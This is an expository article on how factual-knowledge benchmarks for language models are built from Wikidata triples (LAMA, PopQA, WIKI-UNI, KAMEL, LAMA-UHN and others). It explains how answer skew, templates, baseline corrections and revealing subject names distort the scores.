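# Hidden artifacts in benchmarks of model knowledge built from knowledge graphs

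## How a knowledge graph becomes a test of what a model knows

A language model is a program trained to predict words in text. It retains facts from that training, for example that Paris is the capital of France or that Dante came from Florence. To measure how many facts a model retains, researchers need thousands of questions with known answers. Writing them by hand is slow, so since 2019 many researchers have generated them automatically from facts in a public database, most often Wikidata. The result is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of such tests, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) counted 44 datasets proposed or used to test models' factual knowledge.

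A benchmark score depends on both what the model knows and how people built the benchmark, including which facts they picked, how they worded the questions and which answers they accepted. An artifact is a feature of that construction that raises or lowers scores without reflecting the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test. A confound is a second factor that varies along with the one under study, so that either could explain the result. For example, suppose the obscure people in a benchmark share their names with other people more often than the famous ones do. If a model then does badly on questions about the obscure people, the cause could be their obscurity or their ambiguous names, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

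### Wikidata and its triples

Wikidata is a free database launched in October 2012 by the Wikimedia Foundation, which also runs Wikipedia. Anyone can edit it, and automated programs make many of the edits. By October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Most are items, which can be people, cities, films or ideas. Each item has a number that begins with Q, a label, and often some aliases, which are other accepted names for it. The numbers distinguish items that share a label, such as the singer Elvis Presley (Q303) and the album "Elvis Presley" (Q610926).

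Wikidata editors record a fact by linking an item to a value through a property, such as "place of birth" (P19). These three parts form a triple of subject, relation (Wikidata's "property") and object, as in (Dante, place of birth, Florence). One relation can connect many subjects to their objects. A database of triples is called a knowledge graph because one can draw the entities as points and the relations as labelled lines between them.

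Relations differ in how many entities they can link on each side. "Capital of" is close to one-to-one. "Place of birth" is many-to-one, since a person has one birthplace but a city has many natives. "Shares border with" is many-to-many.

A triple contains less information than the Wikidata entry it comes from. In Wikidata, editors can give a property several values (Marie Curie was both a physicist and a chemist), keep conflicting values, and attach a date or a source to each. A triple has no place for the date. One benchmark built from triples includes the sentence "Dani Alves plays with ___", with Barcelona as the answer, but gives no year, even though the answer can change when a footballer changes clubs.

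### From database to text

A triple in Wikidata may not correspond to any sentence that a model has read. *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018) addressed this gap by matching triples to text. It started from 4.6 million English Wikipedia abstracts, the opening passages of articles, and a May 2017 copy of Wikidata with 144 million triples.

Elsahar and his co-authors used software that first finds the names in an abstract and links each one to an entity. Other components standardise the dates and work out which pronouns refer to the article's subject. The matching step then relies on distant supervision, the assumption that a sentence mentioning both the subject and the object of a stored triple probably expresses that triple. They tried three versions of this step. The loosest checks every pair of entities in a sentence, and it produced 11.1 million matches. Another treats every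 sentence in an abstract as being about the article's main entity, so only the other entity has to appear (5.2 million). The strictest also requires words that match the name of the relation (1.2 million).

The loosest version typically errs by attaching a triple to a sentence that contains both names but states a different relation. In an example from the paper, a sentence says that David Bowie was born in Brixton, London, to his mother Margaret Mary, and the software attaches the triple (Margaret Mary, place of death, London). A subtler error appears in the sample record on the *T-REx* project page, which links (Andorra, official language, Catalan) to the abstract on Andorra. The abstract does state that the official language is Catalan, but the character positions in the record point to the opening sentence, where "Catalan" only introduces the country's name in that language.

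Mistakes like these do limited damage to a knowledge test, because test builders mostly keep the triple and discard the sentence. Crowd workers judged 88 to 98 percent of a sample of matches correct, depending on the version. T-REx gives benchmark builders many triples and some assurance that Wikipedia states each of them.

### LAMA: one triple from selection to score

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced the first widely used benchmark of this kind, LAMA ("language model analysis"), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* They wanted to find out whether a language model could do some of the work of a database. They defined a model as knowing a triple if it can fill in the missing object in a sentence that expresses the triple.

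LAMA draws on four sources, including T-REx, a smaller set of facts called Google-RE, and a collection of common-sense statements. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out in *BEAR*, a later benchmark, that later researchers mostly used only the T-REx part. That part has 34,039 facts across 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts per relation. One of them, (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, place of birth, Florence), illustrates each step from knowledge graph to test.

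The first step is to select relations and triples. Petroni's team chose "place of birth" as one of their 41 relations and drew up to 1,000 of its triples from T-REx, including Conti's.

Next, the triple's object must pass a filter. Language models handle text in units called tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. LAMA accepts only single-token objects, because longer answers require extra settings that would make it harder to measure what the model knows. The token must also be on a list of about 21,000 shared by all the tested models. "Florence" passes, but "Togo" fails because the case-sensitive version of BERT splits it into "To" and "go". BERT was Google's 2018 language model and the strongest in the study. Wiland and colleagues calculated that a one-token rule for case-sensitive BERT would exclude 32 percent of the names of 194 UN member countries.

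The common list was meant to make the comparison between models fair. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, while ELMo, an older model, has one of about 800,000. The more candidates a model has to rank, the harder it is for the right one to come first. Without the common list, ELMo would have scored lower because of its larger vocabulary, an artifact unrelated to what it knew.

The researchers then turned each filtered triple into a sentence. For each relation, they wrote one template by hand, with slots for the subject and the object, and used it for every triple of that relation. Conti's triple became "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". Other templates might have drawn out more answers, so Petroni and colleagues described their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows.

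BERT then assigns each token on the list a probability of filling the blank. The largest version, BERT-large, ranked Rome first, followed by Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Rome's lead over Florence was too small to show in the published log probabilities, which are both −1.8 when rounded to one decimal place, or about 17 percent if the logarithms are natural.

This near-tie does not raise the score. The benchmark uses P@1 ("precision at one"), the share of questions on which the top-ranked answer is the gold answer, the one the benchmark counts as correct. Conti's triple scores 0, as it would have if BERT had ranked Florence last or a verb first. The triple would have scored 1 under P@10, which gives credit for a gold answer anywhere in the top ten. BERT had the right object among its top ten for around 60 percent of the T-REx facts.

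Relations that allow several correct objects need an extra scoring rule. Petroni's team wrote that they removed the other valid objects from the candidates before ranking, so that a second correct answer could not lower the gold answer's rank. But Wiland's team writes that for "Germany shares a border with ___", LAMA counts Poland as correct and Denmark as an error. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, so it is worth checking the scoring code before reusing LAMA.

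The last step is to average the scores, first over the facts in each relation and then over the relations. A relation with 200 facts therefore counts as much as one with 1,000. On the Google-RE part of LAMA, for example, BERT-large scored 16.1 on 2,937 birthplaces, 1.4 on 1,825 birth dates and 14.0 on 765 places of death. The published total is 10.5, the mean of those three scores. If every fact had counted equally, the total would have been about 11.0. The difference is small here, but it can be larger with 41 relations of uneven size and difficulty. BEAR, by Wiland and colleagues, instead averages over all facts at once.

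On the T-REx part, BERT-large reached a P@1 of 32.3, with much higher scores on one-to-one relations than on many-to-many ones. The smaller BERT-base got 31.1, and the best of the other language models got 18.3. Petroni's team compared these models with a conventional program that extracts facts from text. They gave the program the sentences that stated the facts and helped it link names to entities, and it got 33.8. BERT-large had come close to that score with no special preparation, and the result attracted wide attention. The paper cautions that BERT may have learned which objects tend to occur near which subjects in Wikipedia without learning the relation between them, and P@1 does not distinguish the two.

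BERT-large has 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) and learned from 3.3 billion words, which is tiny by present standards. Its score of 32.3 is now of historical interest, but the method is still in use.

### The same material as questions

BERT fills in blanks, but the models that came into general use after it, beginning with GPT-3 in 2020, write text from left to right and can answer a question in a sentence of any length. So benchmark builders turned templates into questions and loosened the rule for what counts as a right answer.

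EntityQuestions, the first of two benchmarks that show the change, was originally built to test retrievers, programs that search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues introduced it in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021). They chose 24 relations and wrote a question for each, such as "Where was [E] born?", where [E] stands for the subject. Each relation had to have more than 2,000 triples in T-REx and be easy to phrase clearly. They left out relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender, and included some relations about people and some about other things. They then sampled up to 1,000 facts at random from each relation. On these questions, a neural retriever found a suitable passage among its top 20 results 49.7 percent of the time, against 72.0 percent for BM25, an older method based on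 matching words.

A year later, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested language models on the EntityQuestions facts without giving them documents to search. It also introduced PopQA, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, with templates such as "In what city was [subj] born?" and "Who was the director of [subj]?". The gold answers are all the objects that Wikidata lists for the subject and relation. A model's reply counts as correct if it contains any of them verbatim.

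PopQA is distinctive because it gives every question a popularity proxy, a count that stands in for how well known the subject is. The count is the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. This let the researchers test whether models do better on famous subjects than on obscure ones.

To have enough famous subjects for that purpose, they did not draw triples evenly. For each candidate triple they generated a random number R between 0 and 1 and kept the triple only if

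f > exp(8R − 6),

where f is how often the subject's names occur in an 800-megabyte sample of C4, a large collection of web pages. The right-hand side ranges from about 0.0025 to about 7.4. If f is a plain count, a subject with one mention gets in three times out of four and a subject with eight or more always does. A subject with no mention never gets in, however one scales f. So PopQA, a benchmark made for studying the long tail (the large mass of facts about entities that texts rarely mention), omits the far end of that tail. Once a relation had 2,000 triples, the researchers stopped adding to it.

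| | LAMA, T-REx part | EntityQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
| First used to test | BERT and its contemporaries | retrievers | generative models |
| Relations | 41 | 24 | 16 |
| Size | 34,039 facts | up to 1,000 facts per relation | about 14,000 questions |
| Form of the query | sentence with a blank | question | question |
| Object | one token from a common list | any length | any length |
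| A success is | the gold token ranked first | a suitable passage among the top 20 | a gold answer anywhere in the reply |

GPT-3 answered about 35 percent of PopQA correctly, and GPT-Neo, an open model with 20 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent. The tests differed slightly, because GPT-Neo's prompts included 15 sample questions with answers before each question. GPT-3's prompts left out the samples because the longer prompts would have cost more than $3,000.

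### The knowledge boundary

People usually want such a benchmark to show which facts a model knows and which it doesn't, not just a percentage score. The line between known and unknown facts is the model's knowledge boundary, and where it falls depends on how "knowing" is defined.

LAMA counts a fact as known if the model ranks the right answer first when completing a single sentence. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) instead tests many wordings of the same question, and a wording succeeds if the model gives the right answer a probability above a set threshold, somewhere above 0.5. A fact is inside the model's knowledge boundary if at least one wording succeeds, and outside it otherwise. Facts that succeed under some wordings and fail under others are called "prompt-sensitive".

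For the LAMA query "iPod Touch is produced by ___", BERT-large ranked Apple first with a log probability of −1.6, or about 20 percent. LAMA counts that fact as known. Under the 2024 definition, this wording fails, and the fact is inside the boundary only if another wording does better.

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) names two of the options. Its "outward" boundary includes only facts for which the model answers every available test question correctly, while its "parametric" boundary includes whatever the model's parameters contain, even if some prompts fail to bring it out. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses a program that generates questions and searches for those the model can answer with confidence and those it cannot. A fact can therefore move from one side of the boundary to the other without any change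 in the model.

The most developed practical use of the boundary is deciding when a model should look something up. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that when a version of GPT-3 received a retrieved passage with each PopQA question, the passage corrected a wrong answer on 17 percent of questions but turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10 percent. The researchers therefore set a popularity threshold for each relation and retrieved passages only for subjects below it. Their best system of this kind reached 46.5 percent accuracy, 5.3 points above the best system that treated all questions alike.

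The boundary also matters for abstention, since a model that can recognise a gap in its knowledge can decline to answer. Youssef and colleagues describe one probing method that accepts a prediction only when the model's confidence is high enough. A developer who wants to train a model on new facts also has to know which facts are new to it. In all three cases, someone uses the measured boundary to make a decision. If an artifact makes a model look well informed about some class of obscure subjects, a system with a popularity threshold will stop looking up those subjects.

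### Where artifacts enter

Each step that took Conti's triple from Wikidata to a score of 0 can introduce artifacts, and so can the choices that later benchmarks added.

1. The builders choose the relations. Some relations have few possible answers, or one answer that is far more common than the rest.
2. They choose the subjects. Random draws from Wikidata bring in many entries that hardly any text outside Wikipedia mentions, such as small islands off Antarctica.
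3. They refer to each subject by a name, which may hint at the answer or belong to several people.
4. They word the question, often in a single way for a whole relation.
5. They take the gold answer from the graph, where it may be wrong, incomplete or out of date.
6. They compare the model's answer with the gold answer as strings of characters. LAMA has a query about the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes. BERT-large answered "Labour", the gold answer was "Labor", and the score was 0.
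7. They average, over relations or over facts.
8. They may attach a popularity figure, which is only a stand-in for how often the model met the subject in training.
9. Somebody draws a conclusion, perhaps about a single fact ("the model does not know where Conti was born"), perhaps about everything the model knows.

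## Choosing relations: when the commonest answer is enough

One of LAMA's 41 relations links places to their continents. Wiland and colleagues found that 72 percent of its gold answers are "Antarctica", because many of its subjects are small islands near the Antarctic coast. A program that always answered "Antarctica" would score 72 percent on this relation without any geographic knowledge.

Answer skew is the concentration of a relation's gold answers on a few common objects. The majority baseline is the score a program gets by always giving a relation's most common answer. A score of 75 on the continent relation would barely beat this baseline, so it would be little evidence of knowledge, while a score of 30 would be good evidence on a relation whose baseline is 2.

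### Relation types and LAMA's frequency baseline

How skewed the answers can be depends partly on the relation's type. Answers rarely repeat in one-to-one relations, but they can repeat often in many-to-one and many-to-many relations, especially when there are few possible answers, as with continents or official languages.

Petroni and colleagues published a majority baseline with their results. For each relation, they ranked words by how often each appears as a gold answer in the test data, then scored that fixed ranking as if it were a model's predictions. The table compares this baseline with BERT-large. The last column applies a correction explained below.

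| Relation type | Relations | Facts | Majority baseline | BERT-large | BERT-large, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 1.8 | 74.5 | 74 |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9 | 34.2 | 14 |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0 | 24.3 | 3 |
| All | 41 | 34,039 | 22.0 | 32.3 | 13 |

On many-to-many relations, BERT-large beat the baseline by only 2.3 points. All the language models outside the BERT family scored below the baseline overall.

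The one-to-one score of 74.5 is far above its baseline, but the group holds only two relations, "capital" and "capital of", which express the same kind of fact in opposite directions. The result shows that BERT-large had learned many capitals, but it is weak evidence about one-to-one relations in general.

The sorting into types is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. In their summary of LAMA, Wiland and colleagues list no one-to-one relations, 7 many-to-one and 34 many-to-many, but elsewhere in the paper they give "has capital" as an example of a one-to-one relation. A relation that seems one-to-one from its meaning can be many-to-many in the data, since some countries have two capitals. It is therefore worth checking how the relations were sorted before comparing scores by type.

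### Correcting a score for the baseline

The correction in the table rests on a simple model of guessing. Suppose a language model knows a share k of the facts and answers those correctly. On all other facts it gives the relation's commonest answer, which is right with probability b, the majority baseline. Its score s is then

s = k + (1 − k)b, which gives k = (s − b) / (1 − b).

With scores in percent, this is (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline). For BERT-large, it is (32.3 − 22.0) / (100 − 22.0), or about 13 percent, on all 41 relations and (24.3 − 22.0) / (100 − 22.0), or about 3 percent, on the many-to-many group.

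Correcting for the baseline can reverse a comparison between datasets. BERT-large's raw score on the common-sense part of LAMA was only 19.2, much lower than its raw score on Wikidata facts. But the baseline for the common-sense part was 4.8, and the corrected score is about 15, slightly above the 13 for Wikidata facts.

The formula assumes that the model can identify the most common answer. Petroni's team took the most common answers from the test set, which BERT had no access to. They described the result as an upper bound for a model that always predicts the same objects for a relation. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) cites a fairer version that takes the most common answers from a separate set of Wikidata facts and scores 17.3 on LAMA. With that baseline, BERT-large's corrected score rises from 13 to 18.

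The formula also assumes that the most common answer is right as often for the facts the model doesn't know as for all the facts. Suppose 40 of 100 people were born in London, and a model knows 30 of the 100 birthplaces and answers "London" for everyone else. If those 30 people were all born in London, the model scores 40, the same as the baseline, and its corrected score is 0. If none of them were, it scores 70 and its corrected score is 50, although it knows the same number of birthplaces.

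A model may also have a better way to guess than always giving the most common answer. If it guesses a person's birthplace from the sound of their name, it will beat the majority baseline, and the correction will count the extra correct guesses as knowledge.

Averaging causes a further problem, because correcting an average score can give a different result from averaging corrected scores. If one relation has a baseline of 0 and a score of 50, and another has a baseline and score of 80, correcting them separately gives 50 and 0, for an average of 25. Averaging first gives a baseline of 40 and a score of 65, which corrects to 42. The figures in the table come from averages, so they are approximate. Correcting each relation separately is better, especially when comparing groups of questions with different mixes of relations, such as questions about famous and obscure subjects.

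### WIKI-UNI: the same relations with evenly spread answers

Another way to deal with skew is to remove it from the test. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built WIKI-UNI, a dataset with LAMA's 41 relations in which every answer to a given relation is correct equally often. For each relation, they sampled 50,000 Wikidata triples with single-token objects and dropped those whose objects were not in the model's vocabulary. They then found the median number of times an object occurred in the remaining triples. They deleted objects that occurred less often than the median and, for each of the others, kept a random sample of triples equal in number to the median. The final dataset has about 70,000 facts.

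They then ran BERT-large on both datasets with LAMA's handwritten templates.

| Average over relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the commonest gold answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Questions covered by the five commonest gold answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions covered by BERT's commonest prediction | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| Questions covered by BERT's five commonest predictions | 57.9% | 52.2% |
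| P@1 | 30.36 | 16.47 |

BERT's predictions barely changed between the two datasets, although the gold answers changed completely. On WIKI-UNI, its five most frequent answers still made up more than half of its predictions, while the five most common gold answers covered less than 8 percent of the questions. The correlation between its predictions on the two datasets was above 0.8 for over half of the relations.

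To find out why BERT favoured certain answers, Cao's team removed the subject from each prompt. For birthplace, for example, they left blanks for both the person and the place, and recorded BERT's probabilities for the place. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with BERT's predictions on WIKI-UNI when the subject was included, so the wording alone strongly influenced the answers. Cao and colleagues described BERT's method as "guided guessing", in which the template supplies a set of likely answers and the subject has a moderate influence on the choice. They concluded that BERT's good results on LAMA came mainly from templates that happened to fit the answer distribution.

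The fall from 30.36 to 16.47 shows that skew had raised the LAMA score, but part of the fall may have another cause. LAMA's facts come from T-REx, which matches them to Wikipedia abstracts, while WIKI-UNI's come from Wikidata as a whole. WIKI-UNI's subjects may therefore be more obscure, which would lower the score even if the answers were unchanged. Wiland and colleagues add that 7 of the 41 relations account for more than half of WIKI-UNI's facts, so an average over facts would mostly reflect those seven.

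Every answer in a WIKI-UNI relation is correct equally often, so a strategy that ignores the subject can average at most 1.7 percent. BERT-large still scored 16.47 percent, so it must have used the subject, through knowledge of the person or place or through clues in the name.

Results on WIKI-UNI also show how badly the baseline correction can go wrong. BERT-large's corrected scores are about 11 on LAMA and 15 on WIKI-UNI, so by this measure it did better on the balanced test. The difference is larger for RoBERTa-large, a similar model that Facebook released in 2019. It scored 23.65 on LAMA, just under the majority baseline of 23.93 for its version of the test, so its corrected score is slightly negative. Its corrected score on WIKI-UNI is 12, which a model with no knowledge of the facts could reach only with strong clues from names.

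This is probably because RoBERTa did not guess as the formula assumes. Cao's team found that only 51 percent of its LAMA predictions were of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, compared with 68 percent for BERT. A model that often fails to name a city doesn't get the full benefit of guessing the most common one, so the correction subtracts for lucky guesses that the model never made. A corrected score near zero is therefore a reason to look more closely at a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the model knows nothing.

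### Templates that fit the answers

Cao and colleagues also asked why some templates score higher than others. They compared the distribution of BERT's answers when the subject is hidden with that of LAMA's gold answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Sets of templates with lower divergence scored higher. The handwritten templates had an average divergence of 12.27 and a P@1 of 30.36, templates mined from text had 10.40 and 39.49, and templates found by automatic search had 10.27 and 40.36.

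Some of the improved templates barely express the relation. For the place where someone worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3. The second template is about a different fact, but it makes BERT more likely to predict the cities that are common answers in LAMA.

A closer fit can also come from replacing a poor template. The handwritten template for citizenship, "x is y citizen", scored 0, while "x returned to y" scored 43.6. The original wording is ungrammatical and does not call for a country's name, so BERT had little chance of giving one. When Cao's team put ten solved examples before the original template, its score rose to 43.4, almost matching the new wording. Any template that leads a model to name countries will bring its answers closer to a list of countries, and part of the gain may reflect knowledge that the old wording failed to bring out.

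Across all relations, the ten examples raised BERT's P@1 from 30.36 to 36.23. Cao's team excluded the gold answer from the examples and checked how it ranked among candidates of the same type, such as cities. Adding the examples raised the gold answer's rank on 33 percent of questions and lowered it on 31 percent, so they helped BERT give the right type of answer but not choose the right one within that type.

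In a last experiment, they placed a retrieved paragraph before each question, and P@1 rose to 41.44. It rose from 34.8 to 64.1 on questions where the paragraph contained the gold answer and fell slightly on the others. When they blanked out the answer in the paragraph, P@1 was still 35.66, with most of the gain on questions where BERT could work out the missing word from the rest of the text. These gains come from reading the paragraph, so they are weak evidence of what BERT had stored.

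### Is an even spread of answers fair?

One can object that WIKI-UNI is as artificial as LAMA, because a uniform test penalizes a model for favouring common answers even though this would help it elsewhere. Answers are often common because the world is uneven. More people were born in London than in Florence, so London is the better guess for a stranger's birthplace. Facts in Wikidata are uneven too. In *WikiReading* (2016), a reading test built from Wikidata and Wikipedia, the answer "human" accounts for almost 7 percent of the dataset, while 54.7 percent of the answers occur only once.

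The objection is sound if the aim is to predict how often a model will be right in use. But a skewed benchmark can predict this only if its skew matches that of users' questions, and LAMA's does not. For example, few users ask which continent an island off Antarctica belongs to. LAMA's answer distribution reflects which entries Wikidata editors have created, which of those T-REx matched to text, and which answers fit in one token.

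Relations with evenly spread answers are better for testing what a model knows about particular subjects. "London" is a reasonable guess for any English composer's birthplace, so answering it correctly doesn't show that the model knows where that composer was born. The difference between guessing and knowing matters to a developer who has to decide which questions need a document search.

### KAMEL: more relations and longer answers

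LAMA's relations are also a narrow selection. Kalo and Fichtel tried to widen it with KAMEL, a benchmark of 234 Wikidata relations with 200 test questions each. They matched triples to the full text of English Wikipedia, so that the facts should be in the training data of models trained on Wikipedia. Answers average 4.86 tokens and can be numbers, such as a year of birth. About 9 percent of the questions have more than one gold answer.

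KAMEL tests models that generate text. Each question follows up to ten solved examples of the same relation, which show the model how to write a list of answers. Kalo and Fichtel compute precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the gold answers that the model gave. If a model lists four languages for the actor Natalie Portman and three of them are among her five gold answers, its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 60 percent. The final score, F1, combines the two and is about 67 percent here.

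OPT-13b, a 2022 model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, was the largest model tested. With ten examples, it scored 52.9 on LAMA but only 17.6 on KAMEL. On the 40 relations that the two benchmarks share, it scored 24.0 on KAMEL's questions. So about 29 of the 35 points of difference come from KAMEL's different facts and answer formats on the shared relations, and only about 6 come from its additional relations.

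Several changes within the shared relations could account for those 29 points. Without the one-token rule, the answer to a question about a place can be a village instead of a capital. Kalo and Fichtel sampled at random, so many subjects are obscure. Questions with several answers were also much harder, with F1 scores between 1 and 5 percent for those with three or more. The researchers suggest that the prompts are partly responsible, because most of the solved examples showed only one answer and so did not lead the model to list more.

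The answers in KAMEL are still skewed. OPT-13b's best relation was "animal breed", at 93 percent, because most of the animals with a breed in Wikidata are racehorses and the answer is "Thoroughbred". It scored 91.6 percent on "continent", where many of the answers are "Antarctica". It scored 0 on dates of birth and death, and on "shares border with", where most questions concern small municipalities. Always giving the most common answer from KAMEL's training set scores 9.7 overall, which puts OPT-13b's corrected score at around 9.

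The solved examples can make the skew easier to exploit. Cao's team kept the gold answer out of their examples, but Kalo and Fichtel describe drawing theirs at random from the training set. In ten random examples of "animal breed", the answer will mostly be "Thoroughbred", and a model can copy it with no information about the horse. OPT-13b's score on LAMA rose from 39.8 with one example to 52.9 with ten. The published results do not show how much of this rise came from learning the format and how much from seeing the common answers.

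### Skew in later models

The results on BERT do not carry over directly to later models, which retain far more facts. The clearest evidence comes from BEAR, a benchmark by Wiland and colleagues that covers 60 relations. Within each relation, every answer is correct equally often. A model receives one complete sentence for each candidate answer, and the sentence it assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. Random choice scores 4.7 percent. BERT-large scored 19.9, and Llama 2 13B, a generative model Meta released in 2023, scored 66.9. Answer skew cannot explain a score that high. BEAR is easier than an open question, however, because the model chooses from a list and the builders favoured well-known subjects. Researchers still use BEAR, for instance in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) and *Under the Influence* (2026).

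Generative models still have default answers. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) repeated the hidden-subject test on them by replacing the subject with "He", "She" or "It". They examined 1,209 facts that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts, all of which GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, completes correctly. For 355 of them (29 percent), the model's answer was also among its top ten when the subject was a pronoun. This criterion is loose, because a model that knows someone was born in London will also tend to have London among its top ten for "He was born in". Answers about invented people are stronger evidence, because there are no facts about them to recall. GPT-2 XL gave Canada as the country of citizenship of the invented Balo Windhair, and Llama 2 7B did the same for the invented Wanda Hagel.

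*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a related bias in multiple-choice tests, where models tend to choose the better-known option. The researchers tried prompts that warned models against this. Offering options therefore does not remove the problem if the right answers are usually more famous than the wrong ones.

Many researchers now avoid skewed relations when they build a test. *Inside-Out* (2025) marks 7 of the 24 relations in EntityQuestions as easy to guess, among them occupation, musical genre and country. It keeps only four (spouse, author, manufacturer and record label), which are hard to guess and have a single clear answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses the same four, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses father, mother, spouse and date of birth.

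A relation can have few possible answers without any one of them being common. *Inside-Out* marks "capital" as easy to guess because there are only about 200 national capitals, yet the majority baseline for LAMA's two capital relations is just 1.8. Counting how often each gold answer appears is a more reliable check than judging by the type of answer. Dropping relations also narrows the test, since a score on spouses and record labels does not measure how well a model knows geography.

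The correction formula is still in use, but with a different baseline. Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, tested 18 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions made from a July 2026 copy of Wikidata. Their baseline was the score expected from random choice, 8.64 percent. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 57.6 percent, or 53.6 after correction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a corrected score of −2.3 because it chose "I don't know" on most questions, which scores lower than random guessing under this formula. A random-choice baseline also does not correct for answer skew, since a model that prefers common answers can beat it whenever those answers are correct more often than the other options.

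No published test appears to compare a majority baseline with the strongest models of 2025 or 2026 on a benchmark of this kind, so how much skew adds to their scores is unknown. Anyone with the benchmark's data can compute the baseline just by counting the gold answers in each relation.

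## Subject names that give the answer away

Spreading a relation's answers evenly, as WIKI-UNI does, stops a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but the model can still use the subject's name as a clue.

Some subject names contain the answer, as in "Fiat makes the Fiat Multipla" and "Cologne Cathedral is in Cologne." Others only suggest it, as an Italian-sounding name suggests that a person speaks Italian. When BERT-large ranked birthplaces for Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, its top five were all Italian cities. The model could have produced that list from the name alone.

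Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, explain the problem with an imagined quiz. A friend correctly answers that the actor Jean Marais's native language is French, but could have guessed this because Jean is a typical French name. For Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor, the friend guesses Italian. The friend gets half the questions right without knowing anything about either actor. BERT-base gave the same two answers. It also predicted "Albanian" for Orane Demazis and "Kurdish" for Kad Merad, both French actors.

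LAMA makes such guesses easier because each answer has to be one token from a fixed list, which may leave only a few languages or carmakers to choose from.

### The two filters of LAMA-UHN

Poerner and colleagues removed questions with revealing names from the T-REx and Google-RE parts of LAMA. They called the remainder LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

Their first filter deletes a triple if the gold answer appears anywhere in the subject's name, ignoring capitalization. It removes 12 percent of triples overall, but 81 percent for "manufacturer" and 75 percent for "named after" (Christmas Island is named after Christmas). For "native language", it removes only 2 of 977. The filter misses near matches such as "French Senate", which gives away the country but does not contain "France".

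The second filter deals with people's names, and it uses BERT's own associations to decide which ones are revealing. For the triple (Jean Marais, native language, French), it works as follows:

1. Split the name at the space into "Jean" and "Marais".
2. Ask BERT to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and do the same for "Marais".
3. Take BERT's three most probable answers for each.
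4. Delete the triple if "French" is in either list.

Ceccaldi's triple is kept only if "French" is missing from the lists for both "Daniel" and "Ceccaldi". The filter covers native language, languages used, citizenship, place of birth and place of death, with "country" or "city" replacing "language" where needed. Together, both filters removed 58 percent of the native-language questions, leaving 415 of 977.

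BERT-base's P@1, averaged over 44 relations, fell from 29.2 to 22.3 after the first filter and to 20.2 after the second.

### A control that does not read the name

That drop is weak evidence by itself. Questions with revealing names might be easier for another reason, such as being about better-known products. Also, the second filter deletes only triples for which BERT's associations point to the right answer, so it is bound to remove many questions that BERT gets right. BERT may have stored some of those facts as well.

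A better test is to give the same questions to a model that cannot read the names. Poerner's team built one, called E-BERT. BERT represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and splits "Jean Marais" into three tokens: "Jean", "Mara" and "is". E-BERT replaces all three with a single vector that stands for the actor himself. This vector comes from Wikipedia2Vec, a program that learns vectors for words and Wikipedia articles from Wikipedia's text and the links between its pages.

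BERT cannot use these vectors directly, because its own vectors follow a different scheme. The researchers therefore looked for a linear transformation W that minimises the average of

‖W F(x) − B(x)‖²

over the words x that both systems contain, where F(x) is the Wikipedia2Vec vector for a word and B(x) is BERT's. Because Wikipedia2Vec places words and articles in the same space, W also converts the vector for the article on Jean Marais into one that BERT can process. The rest of BERT stays unchanged.

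E-BERT scored 29.1 on the original questions, 29.2 after the first filter and 28.2 after both. It was level with BERT-base on the original questions and eight points ahead after both filters. If the deleted questions had been easier for all models, E-BERT's score would have fallen about as far as BERT's, so this contrast is the main evidence that BERT relied on names.

The contrast is even clearer within single relations. The table gives P@1 separately for deleted and kept questions, calculated from the published scores and question counts. It also covers KnowBert, another version of BERT with added information about entities, which still takes the names as input.

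| T-REx relation | Questions | BERT-base | E-BERT | KnowBert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, deleted | 791 | 99 | 41 | 99 |
| Manufacturer, kept | 191 | 31 | 43 | 51 |
| Native language, deleted | 562 | 92 | 89 | 74 |
| Native language, kept | 415 | 46 | 82 | 72 |
| Place of birth, deleted | 216 | 59 | 47 | 61 |
| Place of birth, kept | 728 | 10 | 20 | 12 |

BERT-base was right 99 percent of the time when the manufacturer's name was part of the product's name, and 31 percent of the time when it wasn't. E-BERT did about equally well on both groups, so the deleted questions were no easier for a model that could not copy the answer from the name.

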